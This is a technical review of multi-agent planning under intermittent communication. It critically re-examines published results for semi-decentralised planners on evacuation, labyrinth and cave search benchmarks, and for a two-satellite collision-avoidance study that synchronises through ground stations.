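One more sharing state at the patient would remove the loss. If the agents could also share when the boat has arrived and the aircraft is one square away, the boat would know when to wait. Letting them share when both are at the patient would also work, because the boat could then infer from silence that it was alone.

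### A mismatch at the hospital

The published semi-decentralised values imply that neither agent ever attempts a delivery alone, but the written sharing rule allows such attempts. Suppose the aircraft reaches the hospital just before the last stage of a seven-stage plan. If the boat is one square behind, the two are in contact and the aircraft doesn't attempt the delivery. They have no contact if the boat is two or more squares behind or if it has already arrived, so without contact the aircraft can be only 83% sure that the boat is there.

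After a pickup at stage 2, there is a 9.7% chance that one agent is at the hospital while the other is at least two squares behind. The resulting solo attempts lower the expected reward by about 0.44. Under the written rule, the best plan at horizon 7 should therefore be worth about 5.92 rather than 6.36, and should close 79% of the gap.

A hand calculation reproduces the published values at horizons 7 and 8 to five decimal places if it assumes that an agent at the hospital always knows whether its partner has arrived. The program probably allows sharing in more hospital states than the description lists, although an error in the search could have the same effect. Sharing is very valuable under either rule, but the 92% figure seems to come from a rule that allows more sharing than the one described.

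Horizon 6 gives a cleaner test of the algorithm because the team can't reach the hospital in time to deliver, so the hospital rule doesn't matter. A plan in which the agents remember their contacts can earn about 3.19813, slightly more than the published optimum of 3.19807. If the aircraft arrives first, both agents learn this through contact and can attempt the exchange as soon as the boat joins it. Agents that forget the contact have to wait until stage 4, as if they had never been in contact. The best such plan found by hand matches the published value to within 0.00001.

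The difference between 3.19807 and 3.19813 is tiny, but the lower value can't be a true optimum. This supports the suspicion that RS-SDA* makes agents forget what they learned from contact. Forgetting could do much more harm in a problem where agents learn more from each contact.

### The cost of the exact search

Planning for occasional contact was much slower than planning for constant contact or none. The semi-decentralised search took 28 seconds at horizon 6 and 33 seconds at horizon 7, while the other two regimes took at most 2 seconds. At horizon 6, the extra computation improved the value by only 0.015.

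At horizon 8, the semi-decentralised search exceeded its memory limit, while the decentralised search took 156 seconds and the centralised search took one second. The value published for the unfinished search, 10.61275, matches the hand calculation. Al-Husseini and Singh's approximate version also finds 10.61, in under a second, so the exact search had probably found a good plan long before it ran out of memory.

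### A sampled value above the optimum

Al-Husseini and Singh also tested their sampling planner, SDecMCTS, and the fixed-interval method Dec-MCTS. The numbers in brackets are standard errors over 128 runs.

| Horizon | Dec-MCTS | SDecMCTS | Centralised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.83 (1.12) | 5.74 (0.58) | 6.62 |
| 8 | 9.56 (1.37) | 11.26 (0.52) | 10.88 |
| 9 | 11.78 (1.11) | 12.48 (0.43) | 13.01 |
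| 10 | 13.51 (0.88) | 13.26 (0.32) | 13.61 |

Dec-MCTS scores higher than SDecMCTS at horizon 10, but the difference is much smaller than Dec-MCTS's standard error. It also beats the decentralised values at all four horizons, whereas on the Mars problem it did worse than never sharing. Dec-MCTS shares at fixed intervals, so its agents may communicate in states where the benchmark's sharing rule doesn't allow it. If so, the two planners aren't solving quite the same problem.

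At horizon 8, SDecMCTS averages 11.26, although no plan can have an expected reward above 10.88. Al-Husseini and Singh attribute the excess to the limited number of runs and treat the two values as practically equal. Their explanation is plausible because a run earns about 14.6 with a delivery and about 2.6 without one, so the average depends mostly on how many runs end in a delivery. With a 69% chance of delivery, the standard error over 128 runs should be about 0.49, close to the reported 0.52.

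Even if SDecMCTS had found a plan worth exactly 10.61, seven more deliveries than expected would raise its average to 11.26. An average at least that high would occur by chance about one time in ten.

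## Labyrinths and caves: sharing within line of sight

Contact helps the agents avoid mistakes in the evacuation problem, and in the labyrinth problems it can also save them steps. In the problem Al-Husseini and Singh call Labyrinth Search & Return, two agents explore a graph to find a target hidden at one of its nodes. Each step has a penalty of 1, and the team earns 100 when either agent gets back to the start knowing where the target is. The agents can share what they know and choose joint actions only when they are within line of sight of each other.

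When one agent finds the target, a partner who can see it can take the news back to the start. Suppose the start is at one end of a straight passage, with nodes A, B and C beyond it. An agent that finds the target at C after three steps needs three more to walk back. If its partner is at A and can see it, the partner learns of the discovery immediately and reaches the start one step later. The team then earns its reward after four steps instead of six. If the passage had a bend, one agent would have to stand at the bend for this to work.

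Al-Husseini and Singh use six maps with 9 to 12 nodes. Each map's name includes its node count, as in LopsidedY10 and Maze12. The problem probably comes from *Approximate Heuristic Search for Semi-Decentralized Systems*, a 2026 paper by Al-Husseini, Wray, Ward and Kochenderfer for the IJCAI conference on artificial intelligence. Al-Husseini and Singh credit that paper's planners as an inspiration for their own, and mahdial-husseini's code repository contains both the labyrinths and approximate RS-SDA*.

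### Counting the hiding places

The published values show how many hiding places a team can cover in the time available. In LopsidedY10, the target is equally likely to be at any of the nine nodes other than the start. With constant sharing, the value at horizon 5 is 74.67. Each hiding place from which the team can report in time adds 100/9, or about 11.1, and the average penalty can't be more than 5. The only number of places that fits is seven, with an average penalty of 3.11. The same calculation gives the other entries:

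| Horizon | Never share | Share within line of sight | Always share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 9 places | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| 6 | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| 7 | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Sharing within line of sight closes the whole gap here, and it does almost as well on the other maps. Al-Husseini and Singh report a value without sharing for 14 combinations of map and horizon. In 13 of them, the better of their two semi-decentralised plans closes at least 99% of the gap.

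The exception is Maze12 at horizon 6, where line-of-sight sharing closes 66% of the gap between no sharing and constant sharing. The team can cover 10 of 11 places with constant sharing, 9 with line of sight and 7 without sharing. Two different planners reached almost the same semi-decentralised value (77.64 and 77.62), so the maze's layout is a more likely cause of the remaining gap than a poor search. With a seventh step, the team can cover all 11 places with either constant or line-of-sight sharing. As in the Mars and evacuation problems, contact is most useful when the schedule is tight.

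As on the tiger problem, the values without sharing may be slightly too low, because Al-Husseini and Singh took their solver from Koops and colleagues' work on approximate planning.

### Planning by sampling

Exact search soon becomes too slow on graphs like these. Monte Carlo tree search instead estimates the value of each action from many simulated futures. As Best, Cliff and colleagues explain in *Dec-MCTS* (2019), it repeats four phases:

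1. **Selection:** the search follows promising actions down the tree until it reaches a point with an untried action.
2. **Expansion:** it adds that action to the tree.
3. **Simulation:** it plays out the rest of the plan using a simple rule, such as random moves, and records the total reward.
4. **Backpropagation:** it adds the result to the average of every action along the path.

In the selection phase, the search has to balance actions that have done well against actions it has hardly tried. The usual method picks the action $j$ with the highest score,

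$$\bar F_j + 2C_p\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{t_j}},$$

where $\bar F_j$ is the action's average reward so far, $t_j$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $t$ is the total number of tries at this point and $C_p$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $C_p = 0.5$. If going west has averaged 0.60 over 90 tries and going east 0.50 over 10, their scores are about 0.83 and 1.18. The search tries east next, because 10 tries are too few to rule it out.

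In Dec-MCTS, each robot grows a tree containing only its own actions. It then assigns probabilities to its most promising plans and sends both to its teammates. When it simulates a future, it draws its teammates' actions from the latest probabilities it has received. If a message doesn't arrive, the robot keeps planning with the old ones.

The original algorithm by Best and colleagues allows for an unpredictable, intermittent channel, not just the fixed intervals that Al-Husseini and Singh describe. Best and colleagues report good results even when many messages are lost. But their robots exchange plans rather than observations, and the standard version doesn't plan routes to keep the robots in contact.

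### Extracting local policies from a shared plan

SDecMCTS, Al-Husseini and Singh's own planner, starts from the belief the agents hold after sharing. It builds one search tree for the whole team, as if the agents would keep sharing everything. It then extracts a local policy from this tree for each agent to follow when they are out of contact.

The tree can recommend different actions in situations that an agent can't tell apart. Suppose a robot has searched an empty room and doesn't know what its partner has found. The tree contains 30 simulated futures in which the partner found nothing and 10 in which it found signs of the missing person. With the partner's policy held fixed, the robot's options have these average values:

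| Robot's action | Partner found nothing | Partner found signs | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the next room | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Turn back | 40 | 90 | 52.5 |

The robot should turn back, although searching the next room would be better in three quarters of the possible futures. SDecMCTS makes this kind of choice for all the agents' private histories together. For small problems, it tries every combination of local policies. For larger ones, it improves one agent's policy at a time, which can leave the team stuck with a poor pair of policies, as in Sinha and colleagues' example.

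If a history arises during execution that the search never visited, SDecMCTS falls back on a simpler rule, such as a heuristic or a safe default action. When the agents regain contact, they merge their histories and plan again.

Merging information can do harm if the agents don't also coordinate their next actions. In *Entropy-Gated Belief Coordination for Decentralized Multi-Agent Search Under Intermittent Communication*, Abdelnaby and Leahy (2026) simulated teams that search a grid and make contact at random times. They found that merging beliefs at every contact wastes opportunities early in a search, when agents with different beliefs cover more ground. Their selective method placed 59% more probability on the target's true location than simple averaging did. In some representative tests, it even beat a reference method that used every agent's observations at every step.

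Extra information could hurt these searchers because they weren't following optimal joint plans. SDecMCTS chooses a joint action after each exchange, so it can send two agents with the same belief in different directions.

### The planners on one labyrinth

These are the results for LopsidedY10, with the reported spreads in brackets:

| Horizon | Never share | Dec-MCTS | Approximate RS-SDA* | SDecMCTS | Always share |
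|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.78 | 46.43 (18.72) | 74.67 | 74.38 (0.02) | 74.67 |
| 6 | 51.44 | 63.00 (17.77) | 85.67 | 85.30 (0.04) | 85.67 |
| 7 | 51.00 | 76.03 (15.13) | 96.78 | 95.94 (0.06) | 96.78 |

The value without sharing falls slightly at horizon 7 because the extra step adds one more penalty in the four cases out of nine where the team fails, without letting the team cover another hiding place.

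SDecMCTS comes within 1% of the best possible value at all three horizons, but approximate RS-SDA* does slightly better and is just as fast here. But at horizon 6 on two other maps, Ladder10 and HiddenTail11, SDecMCTS matches the centralised value, while approximate RS-SDA* falls short by about 0.4.

The spreads for the two sampling methods can't be the same statistic. Al-Husseini and Singh say they averaged over 128 runs. At horizon 5, every run scores between −5 and 99, so the standard error can't exceed about 4.6. The 18.72 for Dec-MCTS must therefore come from far fewer runs or be some other measure. The 0.02 for SDecMCTS is too small for runs with a randomly placed target, which would give a standard error of nearly 4. Al-Husseini and Singh probably scored each SDecMCTS plan over all nine hiding places, which would leave only differences between plans in the spread.

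Apart from any effect of communication, Dec-MCTS may also do badly in the labyrinth because the only positive reward comes at the end. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Boltzmann-based Exploration for Robust Decentralized Multi-Agent Planning* that Dec-MCTS struggles when rewards are sparse.

### Rescue with unreliable sensors

Labyrinth Search & Rescue uses the same six maps but makes the target harder to find. At each node, an agent's sensor gives a yes-or-no reading that is only sometimes correct. The agents have an "assist" action that ends the task, so they must decide when they are sure enough to use it. Al-Husseini and Singh don't give the sensors' accuracy or the penalty for assisting at the wrong place.

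The exact centralised search ran out of time on all six maps at horizon 10. The other results are as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

| Map | Never share | Approximate RS-SDA* | SDecMCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExtCross9 | 17.62 | 80.11 (4.80) | 81.19 (3.03) |
| LopsidedY10 | 39.91 | 65.00 (5.55) | 59.89 (6.32) |
| Ladder10 | 36.03 | 83.00 (4.29) | 86.63 (2.76) |
| Maze12 | 21.53 | 43.75 (5.24) | 64.67 (5.40) |
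| HiddenTail11 | 21.02 | 73.26 (5.10) | 61.50 (4.45) |
| Mesh10 | 48.20 | 88.10 (2.54) | 88.00 (2.53) |

SDecMCTS is clearly better on Maze12, where its lead of 20.9 is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. It trails by 11.8 on HiddenTail11, but that is only 1.7 standard errors. The differences on the other four maps could easily be due to chance. Averaged over all six maps, SDecMCTS scores 73.6 and approximate RS-SDA* 72.2, so this evidence doesn't show either to be better overall. SDecMCTS has more predictable running times, taking 11 to 33 seconds per map, compared with 4 to 115 for approximate RS-SDA*.

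Both planners do much better than the team that never shares, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. On ExtCross9, the solver without sharing took 3 seconds at horizon 10 on the rescue problem, although it had timed out at horizon 7 on the easier search-and-return problem. It almost certainly used a rougher search for the rescue problem, so a better plan without sharing may exist. Without centralised values, we also can't calculate how much of the gap to centralised planning the two planners close.

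### Learning to search caves

For larger maps, Al-Husseini and Singh add a neural network to SDecMCTS and call the result SDecZero, after AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. *MAPLE* (2026) describes how AlphaZero changed tree search by using a network to predict which moves are promising and how good a position is, so the program doesn't need to play out each simulated game to the end. The network then trains on the search results, which improves later searches.

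SDecZero does the same with beliefs instead of board positions. The network learns from the team's shared search tree, and the agents still extract local policies to use when they are out of contact.

One version also has to learn when the agents can communicate. Its network has an additional output, the communication head, which predicts the probability of contact from the current belief and joint action. The head learns from whether contact occurred in simulated missions. The planner needs these predictions to determine where the agents will have to rely on local policies.

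Al-Husseini and Singh check the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for contact, 0 for none). On the tiger, Mars and evacuation problems, the network learned the sharing rule within a few rounds of training. It made more errors on ExtCross9, where contact depends on which pairs of nodes can see each other.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) also models the state of a link as a function of the agents' situation. It does this to train agents to use reliable messages and ignore faulty ones, so the predicted link state affects how they treat messages rather than how they plan for gaps in communication.

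The cave maps come from the Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The site was the Louisville Mega Cavern, a former limestone mine in Kentucky. Al-Husseini and Singh turned 3D scans of two areas, Tunnels and Chamber, into maps with 15 nodes each. Each map has one graph connecting neighbouring places that a drone can fly between and another connecting places within line of sight.

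The task is search and return with 11 steps. Al-Husseini and Singh compare SDecZero with four standard methods of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Under IPPO, each agent learns separately and treats the others as part of the environment. MAPPO and QMIX use information from the whole team during training, but each agent acts alone afterwards. MASAC is a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic, another common learning method.

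| Method | Training steps | Tunnels | Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDecZero, sharing rule known | 50,000 | 92.31 | 95.11 |
| SDecZero, sharing rule learned | 150,000 | 90.31 | 94.09 |
| MAPPO | 150,000 | 57.30 | 62.50 |
| IPPO | 150,000 | 62.10 | 42.60 |
| MASAC | 150,000 | 44.30 | 53.33 |
| QMIX | 150,000 | −3.14 | −3.14 |

SDecZero beats the next-best method by 30.2 points in Tunnels and 32.6 in Chamber. Since the penalties add up to at most 11, SDecZero must have succeeded in at least 93% of cases in Tunnels and 96% in Chamber. The next-best method succeeded in about 63% to 74% of cases.

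QMIX seems to have learned only to check one node next to the start and come straight back, which would explain its identical scores. A team that does this scores 99 for that node and −11 for each of the other 13, so its average is $(99 - 13 \times 11)/14 = -3.14$.

The table doesn't report the spread of scores, and reinforcement learning results can vary widely between training runs. IPPO's score differs by almost 20 points between two maps of the same size, so small differences between the methods mean little.

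### More information or better planning?

The cave results don't show how much of SDecZero's lead comes from better planning, because the other methods probably had less information. Al-Husseini and Singh write that such methods "enforce strict execution-time decentralization", and they don't mention letting drones share histories within line of sight when running these methods. If the drones couldn't share histories, they faced a harder problem in which each could report only what it had found itself.

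The labyrinths give a rough idea of how much this matters. Across the 14 combinations of map and horizon, a planned team scores 13 to 46 points more with line-of-sight sharing than without it, with a median gain of 32. SDecZero's leads of 30.2 and 32.6 are close to that median. Information could therefore explain the whole lead, but this comparison doesn't prove it because the maps differ.

SDecZero also needs a model of the problem (the transition, observation and reward functions) to simulate futures in its search tree, whereas the other four methods learn from trial and error alone. The simulated steps don't count towards the 50,000 training steps, so SDecZero's lower number of training steps doesn't mean that it learned from less experience.

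A fairer test would be easy to set up, because in search and return the agents' pooled history is little more than a list of the nodes they have checked and whether they have found the target. A researcher could add this list to each agent's input, update it with the partner's entries whenever the two are within line of sight, and retrain MAPPO and the others. Running a good planner on the same caves without sharing would separately measure how much sharing helps.

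Standard learning methods can handle shared information when researchers provide it. In *IMAGINE*, Leite, Conceição and Grilo (2026) trained simulated drones with PPO, which IPPO and MAPPO build on. The drones send sensor data to teammates within range and share their entire maps when they regain contact. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) added learned messages to QMIX, which they describe as not initially using communication.

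### Training for any level of communication

*Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) studies the same difficulty for teams that don't know in advance how well their links will work. Its model, the hybrid-POMDP, adds to the Dec-POMDP a matrix whose entry $p_{i,j}$ is the probability that agent $i$ receives agent $j$'s latest observation at a given step. The model ranges from a Dec-POMDP, in which agents receive only their own observations, to full sharing, in which every entry is 1.

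The MARO method trains each agent to act on the whole team's observations. It also trains a second network to predict the next observations from earlier ones. During execution, each agent runs its own copy of this network and uses the predictions to fill in any observations that haven't arrived.

Santos and colleagues tested MARO with several learning methods, including QMIX. In HearSee, one agent knows where a landmark is but not where it is itself, and the other can see both agents but not the landmark. In SpreadXY-4, some agents know only horizontal positions and others only vertical ones. In the foraging task, agents have to collect food together. The table shows the average scores for QMIX when the probability of receiving an observation varied randomly between 0 and 1:

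| Training method | HearSee | SpreadXY-4 | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own observations only | −62.2 | −1132.6 | 0.55 |
| Full sharing in training, zeros for missing data later | −67.4 | −1146.4 | 0.25 |
| Random gaps in training | −29.2 | −1024.6 | 0.58 |
| MARO | −28.8 | −850.0 | 0.44 |

Training QMIX with random gaps in the data cut its losses in HearSee by more than half. This supports the suspicion that the QMIX agents in the caves would have done better with shared information. Agents trained with full sharing did worse than agents that never shared, because they hadn't learned to cope with missing data. In Spaan and colleagues' larger maze, a policy computed for perfect communication failed similarly.

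MARO's predictions helped a lot in SpreadXY-4 and made almost no difference in HearSee. They hurt performance in foraging, where MARO scored lower than agents that never shared. Predicting missing observations helps only when the predictions are good enough.

MARO would also miss an interesting part of the cave problem. In the hybrid-POMDP, agents can't improve their chance of receiving an observation by moving into view, because that chance doesn't depend on their positions. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026) applies the same model to target search, again with links that fail at random. A version of MARO for caves would need links that depend on the agents' positions, and training in which agents could discover that a detour restores contact.

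### Failure on larger maps

Al-Husseini and Singh report that SDecZero's shared search tree still works well on cave maps with 25 and 30 nodes if the agents can always communicate, but that they couldn't extract good policies for agents that lose contact. They list eight cave simulations among their contributions but give scores only for the two 15-node maps.

They suggest that the shared tree can choose an action without allowing for the loss of contact that follows. Suppose an agent has six steps left and its partner is one step from the start. The target has a 40% chance of being in a deep side passage five steps away, and a 20% chance of being in a nearer room that the agent could search and walk back from in time. With constant sharing, the deep passage is better, because the partner would hear of a discovery after five steps and reach the start on the sixth. If the passage is out of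 sight, the partner can't hear of a discovery in time, so going there earns nothing.

Extraction can't undo this mistake once the agent has set off. If the tree is built as though the agents always share information, an agent also has no reason to return to its partner's line of sight. This does little damage on the small labyrinths because the agents are rarely far from a place where they can see each other. In larger caves, the agents go longer without contact, and the tree's values become less accurate.

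Al-Husseini and Singh propose calculating the tree's values from what the agents would do under the extracted local policies. In the example, the search would then give the deep passage its true value and send the agent to the nearer room. They also suggest training the network on these corrected values, so that it stops steering the search towards plans that work only with constant contact.

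## Spacecraft avoiding a collision: sharing on a timetable

An agent in the caves can restore contact by moving back into view, but a satellite's orbit determines when it passes over a ground station. In a July 2026 study, Kim and colleagues consider two satellites with different operators that are on course to pass within 5 km of each other in 24 hours. Each satellite can push itself forward or backward along its track, and the planner has to decide which should push, when, and in which direction.

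These close approaches, called conjunctions, are common. SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that its Starlink satellites made about 207,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2026. Most earlier planning methods are for one satellite deciding alone. For example, *Markov Decision Processes for Satellite Maneuver Planning and Collision Avoidance* (Kuhl, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is about how far in advance a satellite should move to avoid an object that can't manoeuvre. If both can move, their manoeuvres may cancel out or leave them much further apart than necessary.

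### How ground stations set the timetable

A satellite in low orbit crosses the sky quickly, so a ground station can typically communicate with it for only 3 to 10 minutes per pass (Kim, Eddy and colleagues, 2026, *Free-Placement Optimization of Ground Station Locations for Low-Earth Orbit Satellites*). In the collision study, the satellites can't communicate directly with each other, so each one sends its position estimate and manoeuvre record to the ground, where the operators exchange them.

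A synchronisation stage occurs as soon as both satellites have contacted a ground station. If the first passes a station at 10:00 and the second at 10:40, they synchronise at 10:40. Both use the same six stations, in Svalbard, Antarctica, Hawaii, Singapore, Germany and New Zealand. Kim and colleagues chose these from a larger commercial network because the full network would give almost continuous contact and leave little to study.

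The planner computes the timetable in advance from the orbits. The satellites' actions hardly affect it, since even the largest shift in position, about 130 km, changes the time of a pass by only about 17 seconds. The planner can wait for a scheduled contact but can't create one, whereas the rovers could by choosing a different route. The spacecraft problem therefore doesn't use the feature that Al-Husseini and colleagues consider distinctive of semi-decentralised systems.

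### From six coordinates to one distance

A full description of the encounter needs six numbers: the relative position and velocity in the radial (up and down), along-track and cross-track directions. Dividing all six into intervals would produce far too many states for the planner. The model instead uses

$$s = (\delta p_T,\ v_1,\ v_2,\ k).$$

- $\delta p_T$ is the along-track separation predicted for the time of closest approach if neither satellite manoeuvres again. Its sign shows which satellite will be ahead.
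- $v_1$ and $v_2$ record whether each satellite has made a forward push (+1), a backward push (−1) or neither (0) that it hasn't yet reversed.
- $k$ is the stage. There is one every two hours, plus one for each synchronisation that doesn't coincide with an existing stage.

The model combines the radial and cross-track separations into one distance, $p_\perp$, that stays fixed during planning. The miss distance is then $m = \sqrt{\delta p_T^2 + p_\perp^2}$. Dividing $\delta p_T$ into 20 to 30 intervals gives at most about 270 states per stage.

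At each stage, a satellite can wait or change its speed by 0.5 m/s in either direction. A forward push raises its orbit, so the satellite takes longer to go round and falls behind where it would have been. The lag grows at about three times the change in speed, or 5.4 km per hour. A push 24 hours ahead therefore shifts the satellite by about 130 km, and a push two hours ahead by about 11 km. To shift by only 5 km after an early push, the satellite has to make the opposite push about an hour later, which stops the drift but keeps the separation.

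The model updates the separation by

$$\delta p_T' = \delta p_T + (a_1 + a_2)\, r(k) + \text{noise},$$

where $a_i$ is −1, 0 or +1 and $r(k)$ is the shift that one push at stage $k$ produces. Part of the noise is an error of 2% of the shift for each push. This is 2.6 km for a push 24 hours ahead but only 0.2 km for one two hours ahead, so late pushes are more accurate.

Two details of this formula are questionable. First, it adds the satellites' shifts even when they are travelling in nearly the same direction and both push forward, in which case they fall behind together and gain almost no separation. Adding the shifts would be correct for such satellites if the program counted the second one's pushes with the opposite sign. Second, the rest of the noise depends on the time left until closest approach, not on the time since the previous stage. Over 24 hours, this noise adds up to a standard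 deviation of about 1.9 km with 12 evenly spaced stages and 2.7 km with 27, so adding contacts makes the modelled orbits less predictable.

The reward combines a large penalty for passing too close, a small one for moving too far apart along the track, and a penalty of 2 per push. If all the separation is along the track, the first two penalties are as follows:

| Miss distance | Penalty |
|---|---|
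| 1 km or less | 10,000 |
| 3 km | 5,000 |
| 4 km | 1,464 |
| 5 km | 0 |
| 7 km | 0.8 |
| 10 km | 5 |

Ending up 1 km too close is far worse than ending up 5 km too far apart, so a team unsure of the separation should aim well beyond 5 km.

### What the reduction assumes

The reduction relies on pushes having little effect on $p_\perp$. Kim and colleagues checked this by simulating pushes at every stage of all their test conjunctions. The along-track separation changed by roughly 10 to 130 km, and $p_\perp$ by about a kilometre or less. Without pushes, the simplified miss distance differed from that in a full simulation by at most 55 metres.

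These checks don't account for the fact that delaying one satellite also changes when the two are closest. If they approach head-on, the delay mostly moves their meeting point along the track and hardly changes how far apart they pass. For satellites with equal speeds whose paths cross at an angle $\theta$, an along-track shift of $d$ can change the true miss distance by at most $d\cos(\theta/2)$. This limit is 71% of the shift when the paths cross at a right angle and zero when the satellites approach head-on.

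The final miss distances in the study come from full orbital simulations. If the program searched each simulated trajectory for the actual closest approach, the results account for this effect. If it measured the distance at the originally predicted time, the reported miss distances are too large for steep crossings.

### Two satellites that always know the same things

At a synchronisation, both satellites receive the current value of $\delta p_T$. Between synchronisations, each observes only its own velocity change. In Kim and colleagues' model, the two satellites' beliefs can't diverge during these gaps, although the paper describes gradual divergence as possible.

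A satellite's velocity change follows exactly from its own actions, so observing that change gives it no new information. Each satellite can also work out the other's actions, because it knows the other's policy and neither has private information. They start with the same belief and receive the same measurements, so their beliefs always match. A single controller that received the same measurements at the same times could do no better than the two satellites.

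This problem therefore lacks the uncertainty about a partner's observations that makes Dec-POMDPs so hard. Comparing the regimes measures the value of fresh position data, not of pooling what two agents know. Without synchronisation, the plan is a list of pushes fixed 24 hours in advance.

Real operators who never spoke to each other would still receive new tracking data during those 24 hours. The decentralised team in the study receives none, so its results probably understate how well separate operators would perform. A better test would give each satellite its own imprecise estimate of the separation whenever it contacts the ground. One satellite would then sometimes have better information than the other, and synchronising would combine their estimates.

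### Results in the three regimes

Kim and colleagues simulated 52 conjunctions at altitudes of 550, 800 and 1,200 km, with starting miss distances of 1, 2, 5 and 10 km. The satellites' initial estimate of the miss distance had a standard deviation of 1.4 km. The researchers computed the plans with the approximate version of RS-SDA* and ran each plan 200 times per conjunction.

| Result | Never synchronise | After ground contacts | At every stage |
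|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of synchronisations | 0 | 19.4 | 27.2 |
| Mean miss distance | 7.94 km | 6.95 km | 6.95 km |
| Runs ending between 4 and 7 km | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Runs ending below 1 km | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 4 to 7 km band is the study's target for a safe pass without an unnecessary detour. The decentralised team is safe by the study's standard, but its miss distances vary more and are often too large. The reward should produce this result, because a team that can't check its position needs a larger margin.

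The semi-decentralised and centralised teams have the same average reward, and their course changes are the same to numerical precision, so "near-centralised" is an understatement here. Sharing after ground contacts closes the whole gap in reward. Kim and colleagues describe the rewards only in words, so the size of that gap is unclear.

Even a perfect planner wouldn't put every run in the target band, because the conjunctions that start at 10 km are controls, in which the satellites should usually do nothing and stay outside the band. If the four starting distances are equally common, these controls make up a quarter of all runs, and the highest sensible score is about 75%. The band also doesn't match the reward, since a miss of 4 km counts as on target but has a penalty of 1,464.

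The 28.5% reduction in synchronisations comes from the timetable rather than the planner. The semi-decentralised team synchronises at every opportunity. The centralised team synchronises at all of those stages and at the two-hourly stages without a contact, which adds about eight synchronisations on average. A centralised team that acted only every two hours would synchronise about 12 times, fewer than the semi-decentralised team. The useful finding is that missing those eight updates made no difference, which is plausible when the satellites already get one about every 75 minutes.

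### Which contacts matter

To find out how many contacts the satellites need, Kim and colleagues removed them one at a time and solved the problem again each time. They accepted a removal only if the expected reward stayed within 0.001 of the centralised value, a tiny fraction of the penalty for one push. They stopped when no single contact could be removed. With 19 contacts, this takes at most 190 attempts, compared with more than 500,000 for trying every subset.

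They did this for a head-on conjunction and an oblique one. In both, the satellites could skip the early contacts but needed the ones around each push. This makes sense because early measurements go out of date, while a measurement just before a push helps the satellites choose its timing and direction. Another soon afterwards lets them check whether they need a correction.

The method slightly favours this result because, to save time, it first keeps only the half of the contacts closest to the centralised plan's pushes. It returns to the full timetable only if that half isn't enough. It can therefore show that the early contacts are unnecessary when the later ones are available, but not that the later ones are irreplaceable. Removing contacts in a different order might also leave a different set. Two examples are too few to show how many contacts a typical conjunction needs.

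### Operators' rules of thumb

The study also tested three kinds of simple rule, which each satellite follows separately:

- **Threshold:** push if the estimated miss distance is below 5 km (or 2 km), but wait until the last stage at which one push can still reach 5.5 km. In some versions, one satellite never moves.
- **Selfish:** choose the latest push that should bring the satellite's own miss distance close to 5.5 km, using one of three assumptions about what the other satellite will do.
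- **Fixed lead:** push seven hours before closest approach whatever the estimate, then return towards the original path.

These rules put only 17% to 25% of runs in the target band, mostly because the satellites ended up too far apart. The semi-decentralised plan does much better, but it uses fresh shared measurements, while the rules use only local information. The decentralised plan is a closer comparison, and its 28% is only three percentage points above the best rule. Most of the semi-decentralised plan's improvement therefore seems to come from the measurements rather than from planning the two satellites' actions together.

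### Exchanging data through the ground

In the model, satellites exchange data instantly. That would be impossible in the earlier example, because the first satellite has left its station by 10:40 and can't receive the second satellite's data until its next pass. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and plan to include the delays in future work.

The delays could be long. Kim and colleagues mention Space-Track.org, a US website for sharing orbital data, as one existing channel. SpaceX reports that screening for conjunctions there runs every eight hours, which would give three updates in the planning window instead of 19. Operators can exchange data directly and more often, but an update that arrives after the push does little to help plan it.

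SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a faster tracking system, which delivers screening results within minutes. In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another operator's satellite. Five hours before closest approach, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice and the predicted distance fell to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change by tracking the other satellite, and the Starlink satellite planned its own manoeuvre within an hour. The study's model has no equivalent of this tracking, which needs no message from the other operator.

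Many operators don't share their plans at all. According to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026), SpaceX says that Starlink encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and that only about half of their operators shared flight-path data.

### Two operators with one reward

The model adds both operators' penalties together and has them follow policies from one planner. A push has a penalty of 2 whichever satellite makes it, so the reward doesn't reflect whose fuel is used, although the operators care about this. Kim and colleagues note that the reward can be adapted to operators' preferences, but a single reward can't represent two operators who would each prefer the other to move.

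No formal right-of-way rules determine which spacecraft should move. Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta (2026) explain in *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* that operators often work it out by email. They link this informal process to a 2019 near miss between a Starlink satellite and Aeolus, a European research satellite.

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance*, Hui, Kam and colleagues (2026) instead treat the other satellite as an opponent with unknown intentions. They calculate when a collision would be unavoidable if the other satellite made the worst possible moves. This is safer when the other operator can't be reached, but it can lead to unnecessary manoeuvres when both sides are trying to avoid a collision.

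Actual practice lies between these two assumptions. SpaceX says it usually moves its own satellites. When another operator's satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits, the two companies typically divide responsibility by time: the visiting satellite acts first, well before the closest approach, and the Starlink satellite acts later if the risk remains. The operators agree on this joint policy in advance, so they don't need to contact each other about every manoeuvre. Kim and colleagues could test it on the same 52 conjunctions, where it would be a more realistic baseline than two satellites following separate rules.
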